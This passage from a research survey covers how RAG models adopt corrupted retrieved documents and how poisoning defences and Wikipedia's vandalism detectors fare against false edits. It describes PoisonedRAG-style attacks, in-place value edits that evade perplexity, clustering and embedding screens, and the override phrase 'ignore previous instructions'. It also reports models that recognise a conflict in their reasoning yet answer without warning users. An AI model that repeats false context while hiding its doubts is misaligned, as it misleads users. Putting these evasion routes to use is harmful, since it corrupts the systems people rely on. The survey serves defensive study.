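All five models look equally good with clean documents, so an ordinary test of a RAG system would not show how it handles false ones. Every model did worse with factually corrupted documents than with no documents.

A model's knowledge was a poor predictor of how well it resisted false documents. Without documents, Qwen3-32B scored 4.5 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6. With factually corrupted documents, Qwen scored 53 points lower than it had without documents, while Opus scored only 4 points lower. Part of the gap may come from the software around the models, since Yang, Ma and Du accessed them through different interfaces. They advise reading the results as comparisons of whole systems.

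The severity of factual corruption made almost no difference, changing any model's score by at most about 3 points. This seems to conflict with *ClashEval*, where absurd values were easier to reject, probably because a multiple-choice question has only three wrong options, all of which the exam's writers chose to look reasonable. Also, Claude 3 Haiku wrote the errors when asked for subtle, moderate or obvious ones, and no human checked that they matched those levels. With contradictions, the moderate level lowered scores the most for four of the five models. Sonnet 4, for example, scored 41% at that level and about 56% at the other two.

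The mild result for numeric typos may not apply to agents, because the test was multiple choice. A model could choose the right letter and ignore the garbled number beside it. An agent reading a retention period in a wiki has no answer options to choose from, so a wrong number there could do as much harm as any other false fact.

The mixed condition is much less safe than its scores suggest. With the filter off, the models scored between 75% and 95% even though about 79% of the retrieved documents were corrupted, but most of those corrupted documents still contained the right answer. Of the 13 versions of each article, the clean one and the six with typos or off-topic sentences supported only the right option, three contradictory ones supported both, and the remaining three supported only the wrong option. The factual corruption row is closer to the case of a knowledge base whose only page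 on a subject contains a false value.

The benchmark has other limits. The clean articles are close to an answer key, unlike real documentation. One model wrote all the corruptions, and two of the five models tested come from the same family. The models have probably also seen many MMLU questions in training, which inflates their scores when they answer without documents. This should have made false documents easier for them to notice, since they were unusually likely to know the answer already.

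### Agents that run their own searches

Unlike the models in *RAGSTRESS*, an agent can search again when a result looks wrong. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models a web search tool and 418 factual questions. The agents wrote their own queries and could search repeatedly. Before they saw the results, another model rewrote the relevant passages, replacing the true answer with a false one.

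The researchers compared three kinds of false answer. The table uses "Who is the chancellor of Germany?" as an example question. The last column covers only questions the model had answered correctly without searching in at least two of three attempts.

| False answer | Example | Adopted | Adopted over a known right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible: a real value, once true or easily confused with the truth | Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor | 68.0% | 56.4% |
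| Transplanted: the answer to a different question | 11 | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Invented: a made-up name or an impossible number | Teslan Fengrave | 36.9% | 26.8% |

The models mostly rejected answers of the wrong type, such as a number in place of a person. A made-up name fits the question, and a model has learned nothing about the supposed person that could contradict it. The most successful falsehoods were real values that had once been right or were close to right. Many honest mistakes and outdated pages contain the same kind of value. All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but after reading the altered results, several answered Albert II, a monkey that had flown into space earlier without reaching orbit.

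Yang, Song and colleagues also put 90 of the questions to stronger models, namely Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two newer Claude models (Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5). These models did better, but still adopted the plausible falsehood in 49% to 59% of cases, and in 33% to 40% of cases where they had answered correctly without searching. The samples are too small to rank the four models reliably.

Searching again was of limited use in this experiment because every altered result was consistent with the falsehood. A second search of the open web would often find a true page, so the test is harsh for web search. It is reasonable for an in-place edit to a private knowledge base, such as a company wiki with one page on the subject, where a second search would not find a true page.

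The models adopted false answers more often for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change. In contrast, the keynote paper *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a conflicting document was less likely to sway a model on changeable facts, and that changeability was a better predictor of this than the fact's popularity. The results may differ because the search experiment's adoption rate includes facts the models never knew, and they are less likely to know recent ones. When the models could answer a question unaided, they adopted the plausible falsehood more than half the time for both stable and changing facts.

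Telling six models to compare search results with what they already knew lowered their adoption of plausible falsehoods from 75% to 68%, but also lowered their accuracy with unaltered results from 94% to 91%. Telling them to verify conflicts with further searches lowered adoption to 70% without that loss of accuracy. Training also helped only a little, with the best result, a drop of 4.7 points, coming from rewarding one model for preferring answers that resisted the falsehoods.

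### Errors that models recognise but repeat

Some of the agents noticed a problem but rarely warned the user. Two Qwen models in the search experiment write out their full reasoning before they answer. In runs where they adopted a plausible falsehood, the reasoning mentioned a conflict 50% and 59% of the time and contained the correct answer 18% and 29% of the time. Only one of the 1,401 final answers from these runs included a warning. Across all 14 models and all three kinds of falsehood, 5% of the answers that adopted a false search result included a warning, and one model, Muse Glimmer, wrote three quarters of those warnings.

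A developer could therefore learn more from the reasoning than from the answer. But these figures cover only runs in which the model had accepted a falsehood. They don't show how often the same models express doubts about true results, so the precision of an alarm based on such doubts is still unknown. The reasoning summaries OpenAI provides for its models also mentioned conflicts much less often, in 9% to 15% of the available search summaries.

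Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, found a similar gap when the false claim came from the user. They wrote 300 requests that each contained a factual error and tried them alone and as part of a routine task. When asked to describe the features of Tesla's Model S when it launched in 2008, DeepSeek-V3.2 pointed out that the car reached customers in 2012. When the researchers asked for the same description formatted in LaTeX as part of a literature review, and told the model to cover only what they had outlined, it described the supposed 2008 debut as fact.

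GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the errors when they appeared alone, but only 10% when they appeared in a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99% and 68%, respectively. The task figures exaggerate the problem, because Chen and colleagues tried up to ten wordings of each task and counted a failure if the model accepted the error in any of them. A separate test measured how each part of the prompt contributed. With all parts present, GPT-5.1 fully accepted 30% of the errors and Sonnet 4.5 fully accepted 4%, which is probably closer to what a single request would produce.

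The parts that discouraged extra comments did the most damage, followed by limits on length. For GPT-5.1, a phrase such as "no need to verify the basics", along with some added background, raised full acceptance from 18% to 61%. People often give agents instructions like these because they want a configuration file or a finished paragraph without commentary. The experiment didn't test retrieved documents, so it is only indirect evidence about corrupted knowledge bases. Real assistants often have to weigh a user's claim, a document and their own training at once. Li, Li and colleagues point out in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* that earlier research mostly tested only two at a time.

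### Signals inside the model

If a model registers an error without reporting it, a developer with access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, might be able to detect the error from them. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations to predict a label such as "corrupted" or "clean". Yang, Song and colleagues trained probes on three models that had just received the output of a calculation. Given one altered output and one correct one, the probes would rank the altered one as more suspicious at least 99% of the time.

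*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) also reports that a probe detected corrupted context almost perfectly. But the probe's signal didn't predict whether the final answer would be wrong, and the model's stated confidence didn't reflect the signal. Policies that used the signal to make the model try again corrected some wrong answers, but made correct answers wrong at a similar rate.

The calculation result is encouraging, but it covers a case where the model can often estimate the right answer itself, so its activations can reflect a mismatch between that estimate and the output. A probe can only read information that the model has, and the model cannot work out a company's retention period the way it can estimate a sum.

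Developers can also change a model's activations to make it more sceptical. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* that a single direction in the activations controls whether a model favours the document or its training, and that a direction learned from simple factual conflicts also works on RAG and memory tasks. This control changes how much the model trusts documents in general, so true documents lose influence along with false ones. When Yang, Song and colleagues pushed three models hard towards distrust, all three adopted fewer false outputs but made more mistakes with correct ones. Chen and colleagues used a similar method to make a Qwen model correct 58% of the errors it had previously let through, but its score on a general reasoning test fell from 78% to 61%.

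### Facts the model never learned

Most of these experiments use public facts that many models learned in training. *PoisonedRAG*, for example, uses the false claim that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. Companies build private knowledge bases largely for facts that models did not learn in training. If someone changes the backup period in a company wiki from 90 days to 60, the model never learned the true value. In the formula above, p_θ(a | q) does not favor 90 over 60, so the answer depends entirely on the page.

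General knowledge still helps a model detect extreme values. Its training data includes enough about backups for it to identify a retention period of 9,000 years as unusual, and perhaps one of 9 days. But an attacker can evade this check by choosing a false value that is plausible.

The model's training data may also be out of date. After a country elects a new leader or a software library renames a function, a correct page contradicts the training data just as a corrupted page would. A model that flagged every such conflict would raise most of its alarms on recently updated pages.

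Obscure public facts are an intermediate case. The model may have seen them only once or twice in training, and the 95% switching rate for GPT-5.5 suggests that this is too little for it to reject a confident document that contradicts them. When the subject is invented, as with bixonimania, the model has no prior knowledge with which to contradict the document.

More capable models will probably know more public facts and may get better at keeping to them when a document contradicts them. That would not help them notice a false retention period on the backup page, because the true period appears only in the company's own records.

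## Screening text and embeddings for anomalies

Anomaly screening looks for signs that someone manufactured or altered a text, such as garbled wording, a group of near-identical passages or an unusual effect on the answering model. It works on private documents as well as public facts because it doesn't compare claims with the truth. For example, a detector can flag a page that misstates how long a company keeps its backups without knowing the correct figure. For the same reason, it misses any falsehood that leaves no such signs.

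### Perplexity and suspicious wording

To compute perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text, a detector needs only the passage and a small model. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, use this score:

f(R) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(rᵢ | r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Here, R is a passage of n words, and p is the probability the model assigns to each word given the words before it. Strictly speaking, perplexity is the exponential of this score, but both rank passages in the same order.

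Screening by perplexity did little against PoisonedRAG in the original paper, and Zhou, Lee and colleagues found in *TrustRAG* (2025) that the perplexities of clean and planted texts overlap considerably. Cheng and colleagues tried to improve perplexity screening by splitting each passage in two and scoring the halves separately. A planted passage often joins text written for the retriever to a false story, so one half may read much less naturally than the other. Their system flags a passage if the difference between the two perplexities, or the higher of the two, is unusually large compared with 1,000 passages sampled from the knowledge base. It also flags passages that are suspiciously similar to the question. The table shows results on Natural Questions with PoisonedRAG texts in the knowledge base.

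| Detector | Planted texts missed | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole text | 40.7% | 69.7% |
| Perplexity in windows | 29.2% | 20.4% |
| Split passages plus similarity to the question | 3.8% | 2.8% |

Here, a detector based on the perplexity of the whole text flagged clean texts more often than planted ones. The improved system did very well, but it was tested against attackers who know the retriever's parameters. Such attackers can adjust their wording to suit the retriever, which tends to produce the clumsy first half that the system detects, whereas text written as continuous prose has no such break between halves.

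The description of the similarity filter is also hard to reconcile with its reported results. The paper sets the threshold at the 97.5th percentile of scores among randomly sampled texts, nearly all of them unrelated to the question. In a collection of 2.7 million texts, about 67,000 would score above that threshold, including every passage the retriever returns. A filter built this way would reject every retrieved passage, so the code behind the reported 2.8% presumably sets the threshold differently.

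An in-place edit barely changes a page's perplexity. Suppose an edit changes "90" to "9" on a 100-word page, and the model gives "90" a probability of 10% and "9" a probability of 1%. If the other words' probabilities stay the same, the edit raises the log of the perplexity by ln(10)/100, or about 0.023. Uncorrupted passages differ from one another by far more than that.

Another approach is to use a list of patterns to search for suspicious phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", but this misses plain false statements. A developer could instead ask a language model to read the documents and report anything that looks planted. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model doing this found 9 of 12 absurd insertions but only 6 of 12 statements whose meaning had been reversed. Eight of the absurd insertions used the same phrase, "dolphin choir", so the higher figure comes from examples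 with little variety. When the test included large batches of documents, for which the model mostly made up its findings, it found only 18% of the absurd insertions and 13% of the reversals.

### Trained filters

Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, start from the observation that an attacker packs a planted text with words from the target question and the false answer. Their FilterRAG system gives the question and one passage at a time to a small language model, which writes an answer. It then measures how densely the passage repeats the words of the question and that answer:

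Freq-Density = Σ (occurrences of each matching word in the passage) / (number of different words in the passage)

Words match if their meanings are close enough, so synonyms count. If matching words occur 12 times in a passage with 40 different words, the density is 0.3. The default threshold is 0.2, so the system would discard that passage.

Results depend heavily on the threshold. On MS-MARCO with GPT-4 answering, a threshold of 0.1 limited attack success to 5% but removed so many legitimate passages that only 62% of answers were correct. A threshold of 0.2 gave 9% attack success and 84% correct answers. At 0.5, attack success was 54%.

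To avoid relying on one threshold, Edemacu and colleagues also trained classifiers on several features: the density, the passage's perplexity, the probability of the small model's answer and the raw count of matching words. This version, ML-FilterRAG, requires examples labelled as planted or clean. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o answering, it cut attack success from 86% to 3%. Accuracy was 80%, compared with 83% for a clean knowledge base.

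Both filters were tested only against PoisonedRAG, and GPT-4o wrote the extra planted texts in imitation of the original ones. The classifiers were therefore trained and tested on the same style of attack. An in-place edit leaves little for them to detect. If someone changes 90 to 9 on the backup page, the small model's answer also changes to 9. The page still contains one number that matches the answer, so the page's density stays the same. A well-written help page that repeats the user's question and answers it briefly could also score high, and the filter would then discard a good source.

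Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, trained the retriever itself to rank false passages lower. (Cheng and colleagues also call their perplexity system RAGuard, but the two are unrelated.) A language model rewrote genuine passages to add fabrications, contradictions or faulty reasoning. Training then pushed the retriever to score each genuine passage at least 0.2 higher than its false version:

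L = max(0, s(q, d⁻) − s(q, d⁺) + 0.2)

In this formula, s is a passage's cosine similarity to the question q, d⁺ is the genuine passage and d⁻ is the false one. Training stops adjusting the retriever for a given pair once the gap between the two passages' similarities reaches 0.2.

With 10% of the passages poisoned, this training reduced attack success only from 10.1% to 7.2%. With 5% poisoned, attack success was higher with the trained retriever (9.1%) than without the training (6.1%). The samples were small, but there is also reason to expect a weak effect, because a retriever can memorise which version of a training passage was genuine or learn patterns typical of the model that wrote the false ones. Neither helps it identify whether 90 days or 9 days is correct on an unfamiliar page.

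### Clusters and outliers

A detector can compare the embeddings of all the passages retrieved for a question instead of judging each passage separately. TrustRAG, a system by Zhou and colleagues, does this because attackers often generate several planted texts from the same prompt, which makes those texts more alike than genuine passages are. The system splits the retrieved embeddings into two groups using k-means, an algorithm that clusters points around their averages. It then uses ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences, to check that the tighter group consists of near-copies before discarding it.

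The table shows how often PoisonedRAG succeeded on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B answering from five passages.

| Planted passages among the five | No defence | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% |

A single planted passage has no copies to cluster with, and Zhou and colleagues observed that such passages are scattered among the clean ones. TrustRAG therefore adds a second stage, in which the model compares the passages with what it learned in training. This lowered the attack success rate with one planted passage to 9%, but only because the questions concerned public facts that the training data could have included.

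Clustering can also remove honest text. When Cheng and colleagues tested TrustRAG as a rival to their own system, it discarded 55% of the clean passages on Natural Questions during a PoisonedRAG attack and 20.5% without one. A competitor's test may not show a system at its best, but the problem is inherent in the method. *GuardRAG* (2026), which presents a newer clustering defence, acknowledges that honest documents that closely agree can look like coordinated poison, and that the poison's pattern may be too weak to detect when few planted documents are retrieved. Company wikis are full of such honest text because people copy policies and templates from page to page.

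Outlier detection assumes that a planted passage will differ from the others retrieved with it. The detector averages the embeddings of the retrieved passages and flags any passage whose embedding is far from that average. This can catch an off-topic passage, but an attacker who wants a passage retrieved has a strong reason to keep it on topic.

### Signals from the answering model

A planted passage has to change the answer to do any harm, so a detector can measure that effect directly. The second part of Kumar and colleagues' system generates an answer from all the retrieved passages, then another with each passage left out. It gives passage i the score

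Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 · max(0, ΔHᵢ)

sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the full answer and the answer without passage i, and ΔHᵢ is how much removing the passage lowers the model's uncertainty. The system discards the passage with the highest score and answers again from the rest. Scoring five passages takes six rounds of generation, not counting the final answer, but the method doesn't require labelled examples or access to the model's internals beyond word probabilities.

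In the completed tests on Natural Questions, no attack succeeded with this filter in place. However, each condition had only one run, with 33 to 190 questions open to attack, and the main tests put at most one planted passage among the five. Kumar and colleagues point out that two planted passages with the same false claim would protect each other, since removing either one alone leaves the answer unchanged. They also warn that a date wrong by one year may change the answer's embedding too little to detect, and that the filter can remove an honest passage that is the only source of a fact.

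That last weakness is severe for a private wiki. If only one page gives the backup period, removing that page changes the answer from a number to "I don't know", whether the number is right or wrong. The score therefore reflects how much the answer depends on the page, not whether the page is corrupt.

Other detectors use the model's activations. *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) records the activations across all layers at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. A neural network condenses them into an embedding, and the system assigns the response the same label as the closest match among about 100 known examples. Across five models and three datasets, it caught 97% to 99.9% of poisoned responses, with false positive rates between 0.1% and 7%. It needs access to the model's internals and examples of successful attacks to train on, and it doesn't identify which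 document caused a flagged response.

These figures don't show that the activations contain a general signal of falsehood, because the network could have learned to recognise the style of the planted text instead. In training, one class consisted of correct answers from accurate text and the other of the attacker's answers from planted text. Another result in the paper supports this reading, since a text classifier that did not use the activations caught 95% to 98% of the attacks, although it usually raised more false alarms. None of the attacks replaced a single value on a genuine page with another plausible one.

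*When Context Bites* (2026) proposes detecting attacks from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs different parts of its input. During an attack, attention converges on the poisoned documents, while in normal use it spreads over all the relevant ones. The paper reports that this pattern reveals even attacks that fail to change the answer. But if a knowledge base has only one page on a subject, attention may well converge on that page in normal use too.

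### The Evaluation Agent

Giri and colleagues combined several of these ideas in a system called the Evaluation Agent. Its poison detector examines five signals for each retrieved passage:

- **Wording:** phrases that try to override instructions, or that mark a contradiction.
- **Formatting:** excessive capitals or repetition.
- **Internal consistency:** an entailment check between the first and second halves of the passage.
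- **Agreement with other passages:** entailment checks between pairs of passages.
- **Distance:** how far the passage's embedding lies from the average of the retrieved set.

The system combines these into a poison probability P for the retrieved set, giving more weight to passages that match the question closely. It then calculates a trust score:

T = 0.40 F + 0.35 C + 0.25 (1 − P)

F measures how strongly the passages support the generated answer, and C how well they agree with one another. The system flags the case if T falls below 0.5. Because P can lower T by at most 0.25, a passage that is almost certainly poisoned could still pass. When P exceeds 0.70, the system therefore multiplies T by

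1 − 0.4 × (P − 0.70) / 0.30

For example, if T is 0.59 and P is 0.9, the multiplier is 0.733 and the final score is 0.43, which is low enough to be flagged. In a test with mixed types of corruption, this correction raised recall from 13% to 40%.

F, the term with the largest weight, checks grounding, so it rises when the model repeats a planted falsehood. On its own, F detected none of the poisoned samples.

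Giri and colleagues tested each type of corruption on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Each run had about 15 poisoned samples out of 100, so the 95% confidence intervals in the table are wide.

| Corruption | Recall | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | 100% | 80–100% |
| Added contradiction | 53% | 30–75% |
| Subtle false qualifier | 20% | 7–45% |
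| Entity swap | 0% | 0–20% |

The system assigned entity swaps an average poison probability of about 0.32, compared with 0.99 for injected instructions. Its accuracy in the run with entity swaps was still 85%, the same as it would score by calling everything clean. Two repeat runs detected about one swap in 30. Retrieving five passages instead of three did not improve recall in the mixed test, and Giri and colleagues conclude that better tuning would not solve the problem. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the system's accuracy was 73%, 12 points below what it would score by calling everything clean.

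The system did catch some entity swaps in a separate test on 40 secure-coding rules. It flagged 7 of 12 edited samples (58% recall) and 17 of 68 clean ones (29% precision overall). Flagging the same number of samples at random would have caught three or four edited ones, so the signal was probably real but weak.

Giri and colleagues explain that changing a structured identifier or value in one rule makes that rule inconsistent with others, which the entailment checks can detect. The rules all concern software security, so a search for one often returns related ones. A question about a popular misconception is less likely to retrieve a second passage containing the same fact. Retrieving related rules together may also cause some of the false alarms, because a clean rule looks suspicious when it appears alongside an edited one that contradicts it.

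Overlap between documents did not help detect the other types of corruption. In the secure-coding test, the system caught none of the added contradictions or weakened recommendations. A rule that presents an unsafe practice as acceptable in some cases can be compatible with every other rule in the collection.

### The embedding blind spot

Clustering and outlier detection on embeddings can only find corruption that noticeably moves a passage's embedding. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) measured how far embeddings move when someone changes a number in tax and benefits guidance. Raising the standard deduction for a head of household from $22,500 to $72,500 left the cosine similarity between the old and new passages at 0.9998, where 1 means the embeddings point in exactly the same direction.

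Patil tested 174 such edits with two embedding models, MiniLM and BGE. A detector that flags a passage when its similarity to the original falls by more than 0.05 or 0.08, the usual thresholds, would have caught none of them. A threshold of 0.02 would have caught one edit with MiniLM and three with BGE. For 100 edits to real documents from the US tax authority, the similarity never fell below 0.9974.

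The paper also offers a proof that every embedding model must have this weakness. Many models calculate an embedding η(d) by averaging a list of numbers hᵢ for each of the n tokens in a document:

η(d) = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ

Suppose an edit replaces t of those tokens, and no token's list moves by more than a distance B. The embedding then moves by at most

(t/n) × B

If the number takes up two tokens of a 200-token passage, the limit is 1% of B. The limit shrinks as the passage gets longer, and it does not depend on the false number's magnitude.

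The argument relies on the lists for the unreplaced tokens staying the same. In a transformer, the design behind modern embedding models, attention lets every token influence the others, so changing "22,500" can also alter the lists for "deduction", "household" and all the remaining words. The sum then has n changing terms instead of t, the factor t/n disappears, and the embedding could in principle move by as much as B. The proof also covers only models that average their tokens, while BGE models normally take the embedding from a single special token at the start.

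Another mismatch is that the theorem limits the straight-line distance between two embeddings, but the measurements give 1 minus their cosine similarity. For embeddings of length 1, the distance is √(2(1 − cos)), so a similarity of 0.9998 corresponds to a distance of 0.02, a hundred times the reported shift of 0.0002. The blind spot is therefore an observed property of the models Patil tested, and a model trained to be sensitive to numbers might not have it.

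Software can measure small shifts in an embedding, but these help identify false edits only if false edits move the embedding more than honest ones do. A file hash already reveals that a page has changed. Patil found that a $50,000 change moved the embedding about as much as a $1 change, and that changing a year moved it more than changing a dollar amount. In a test on artificial passages, an embedding detector caught 79% of the edits that substituted a previous year's values, mainly because the year in the text changed too. It caught at most 4% of the edits that changed only an amount. Honest annual updates also change the year, so this detector would probably flag many of them while missing the false deduction.

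Independent evidence comes from *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question had two answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. A model passed if it placed the correct answer's embedding closer to the question's than the wrong answer's. On average, the models passed 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built on large language models did somewhat better, and the best reached 74% on numbers such as 0.8. With four-digit whole numbers, the average was no better than chance.

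Detectors that work on the words themselves can catch many changes to numbers. In *MedFabric* (2026), a test of detecting small fabrications in medical answers, a representative detector caught 76% to 82% of changes to numbers and directions but only 59% of flipped negations. The number of words changed did not affect the detection rate. To find a wrong number, a system has to extract the value and compare it with another source, as Patil's own system does with a register of claims.

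### Which corruptions leave a trace

Most of the traces these detectors find come from an attacker's efforts to get a new document retrieved and believed. A pasted question raises the density of matching words, several versions of the same story form a cluster, and an injected instruction contains recognisable phrases. A sentence added to a genuine page sometimes leaves a trace too, by contradicting the text beside it. A single document in ordinary prose leaves much less for a detector to find, and the attacks described earlier have been moving towards such documents.

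Someone who edits an existing page can skip this work. A plausible new name or number creates a detectable conflict only if another retrieved passage states the same fact. Deleting the legal-hold exception from the backup page may not create a conflict even then, because "90 days" is compatible with "90 days, except under a legal hold". Outdated values show no signs of tampering because they were correct when written.

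Screening is therefore worth running to catch planted documents, particularly when an attacker adds many at once. It provides almost no assurance that individual values on otherwise genuine pages are correct. For example, a company wiki could pass every test in this section and still contain the wrong retention period.

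## How Wikipedia catches false edits and which ones it misses

Wikipedia stores every version of every page, with the time of each change and the account that made it. Reviewers can therefore check which account added a passage and what it replaced, information that is unavailable to a screening tool that sees only the passage. Volunteers called patrollers go through recent changes and revert the bad ones, restoring the earlier version. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) reports around 16 page edits per second across all languages. Volunteers can't read them all, so software scores the edits, reverts some automatically and points patrollers to others.

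### From an edit to a score

Suppose someone changes a year in an article from 1912 to 1921. Wikipedia publishes most edits at once, so the wrong year is already visible while the software works through these steps:

1. A program compares the new version with the old one and lists what the editor inserted, changed and removed.
2. It computes features, which are numbers describing the change and the person who made it, such as how many references the edit removed and how old the editor's account is.
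3. A model trained on past edits combines the features into a score between 0 and 1. Most current models estimate the chance that somebody will revert the edit.
4. The program compares the score with a threshold. Above a high threshold, a bot reverts the edit. Above a lower one, the edit stands out in the patrollers' list. Any other edit stays until a person happens to notice it.

A bot needs a high threshold because it reverts edits before anyone has checked its decision. Patrollers can tolerate more false alarms, since they look at an edit before reverting it. An agent that reads the page before a bot or patroller reverts the edit gets the wrong year.

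### ClueBot NG

The English Wikipedia's best-known automatic reverter is ClueBot NG, which volunteers launched in 2010. Earlier bots used handwritten rules and lists of bad words. They caught only 5% to 10% of vandalism, according to ClueBot NG's own page, *User:ClueBot NG*.

ClueBot NG learns from edits that people have classified as vandalism or constructive. For each word, it counts how many edits of each kind added that word and calculates how strongly the word indicates vandalism. It does the same for two-word phrases. A neural network then combines these results with other statistics about the edit being checked.

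The bot's operators choose what share of constructive edits they are willing to revert by mistake, and the software finds the threshold that catches the most vandalism within that limit. With a limit of 0.25%, the bot caught about 55% of vandalism. The operators later tightened the limit to 0.1%, and the bot then caught about 40%. They measured these rates on a random sample of edits, each reviewed by at least two people. At the 0.1% limit, if 70 of every 1,000 edits were vandalism, the bot would revert 28 of them, plus about one good edit, and leave 42 for people to find.

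ClueBot NG's final rules protect good editors by exempting anyone on a whitelist and anyone with many edits and few warnings. An attacker can get the second exemption by first making enough harmless edits. The bot also normally reverts the same editor on the same page only once a day. Even without these rules, it would probably not revert a change from 1912 to 1921, because the edit adds no word that vandals favour.

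### ORES and the revert-risk models

Patrollers have long used scores from ORES, a service of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia. The Foundation's public task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator, has older figures for the English Wikipedia in *more better model information and threshold optimizations*. They imply that patrollers could skip 74% of edits and still see 91% of the damaging ones. ORES needs a separate model for each language and relies on fixed lists of bad or informal words.

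The Foundation has since built two "revert-risk" models. One works in every language because it doesn't use the article's wording. According to Wikimedia's *Machine learning models/Proposed/Language-agnostic revert risk*, it uses counts of features such as references, images and links before and after the edit, along with the age of the editor's account and the number of earlier edits. Changing 1912 to 1921 doesn't affect those counts, so the score for that edit depends almost entirely on who made it and which article it was in.

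The other model, by Trokhymovych and colleagues, covers 47 languages and does read the text. Four fine-tuned language models examine inserted text, removed text, changed sentences and the page title. A final classifier combines their outputs with information about the edit and the editor.

The team tested this model on a week of edits from July 2022, of which about 7% were reverted. Their main measure was AUC, the chance that a model gives a random reverted edit a higher score than a random edit that stayed, which is 0.5 for guessing. In the languages that ORES also covers, ORES scored 0.84 and the new model 0.88. When each model's threshold was set to catch 75% of the reverted edits, 22% of the edits ORES flagged had been reverted, compared with 28% for the new model.

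Much of that performance comes from knowing who made the edit. Simply flagging every edit by an unregistered user gave an AUC of 0.75. Taking the user information out of the new model lowered its AUC from 0.88 to 0.84, while taking out the language models lowered it only to 0.87. The language models help most with text that is obviously bad. In one example, someone added a remark about people's "ugly face" to the article on balaclavas, and the inserted words were among the strongest reasons for the edit's high score.

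The Foundation sets a separate threshold for each language edition, aiming to flag about 15% of the edits that nobody reverts. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* gives the results of a revert-risk model on edits made since August 2024. The percentages below are calculated from its counts.

| Wikipedia edition | Reverted edits that the model flags | Flagged edits that people reverted |
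|---|---|---|
| German | 80% | 18% |
| Japanese | 56% | 9% |
| Lithuanian | 97% | 23% |
| Malay | 30% | 14% |
| Urdu | 80% | 1% |

On Urdu Wikipedia, the model flagged 126,000 of about 808,000 edits, but people reverted only 1,526 edits in total. Where reverts are this rare, a flag is weak evidence that an edit will be reverted. On Malay Wikipedia, the model missed 70% of the reverted edits at the same false positive rate, so a model may not work equally well in every language.

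Errors matter more when software reverts edits automatically. Automoderator is a Wikimedia Foundation tool that reverts edits with very high revert-risk scores on wikis that choose to use it. *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator*, on Wikimedia Phabricator, estimates what the tool would have done on the Simple English Wikipedia during the last week of January 2026. The developers used a threshold that they expected to produce about 1% errors. Automoderator would have reverted about 580 of 4,508 edits, while people and bots together reverted only 509, so at least 70 of its reversals would have been of edits that nobody else reverted. One developer concluded that the threshold, which came from Indonesian Wikipedia data, probably didn't suit this wiki.

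The published error rates for these bots aren't directly comparable. ClueBot NG's 0.1% is the share of all constructive edits that it wrongly reverts. Automoderator's 1% is the share of its reversals that are errors, and a reversal counts as an error only if someone other than the original editor undoes it, so the figure leaves out wrongly reverted newcomers whom nobody helps. By the same definition, the bot already running on the Simple English Wikipedia had an error rate of 6.2%, but that is based on about two errors in 32 reversals.

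### Wikidata

Wikidata is a database of facts that anyone can edit, and it supplies Wikipedia, search engines and voice assistants. Each fact links an entity, a property and a value, such as Bulgaria, national anthem and the anthem's title. In 2017 a vandal replaced that title with "Despacito", a pop song, and iPhone users who asked for Bulgaria's national anthem got that answer. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to introduce a newer detector.

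Wikidata is a useful comparison for the wrong retention period on a company wiki, because an edit there can change just one value. The new detector turns each change into text by replacing Wikidata's internal codes with English labels and adding a word for the type of change. A multilingual language model then scores the text, and a classifier combines that score with information about the editor.

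The detector's AUC was 0.924. Patrollers using it would have to read 29% of edits to find 99% of the vandalism, compared with 55% using ORES. A version that used only the content of the edit did about as well as one that used only information about the edit and the editor. The content is therefore more helpful for detection than it was on Wikipedia, though it probably helps least with obscure values, such as the population of a small village.

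Most of this evaluation counted reverted edits as vandalism, so the team also asked an experienced editor to judge 1,000 edits. The AUC was 0.932 after the team dropped the 245 edits that the editor marked "Not Sure". Those are probably the edits most like plausible false values, and the test doesn't show how the model handles them.

### Reverted edits and false edits

Whether an edit was reverted is a poor label for whether it was false. Editors also revert true statements because they are badly written, lack a source or belong in another article. The Wikimedia Foundation says its language-agnostic model predicts reverts whether or not the edit was made in good faith. Other reverts come from editors undoing their own work or from edit wars, in which people keep reverting one another. Trokhymovych and colleagues removed 57.7% of the Wikidata edits labelled "reverted" for these two reasons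 when they prepared their data.

Errors in the other direction matter more for factual corruption. If nobody notices a false edit, the training data label it "not reverted", and the model learns from it as an example of an acceptable edit. Let x be an edit's features, R the event that someone reverts it and F the event that it is false. Then

P(R | x) = P(F | x) · P(R | F, x) + [1 − P(F | x)] · P(R | not F, x)

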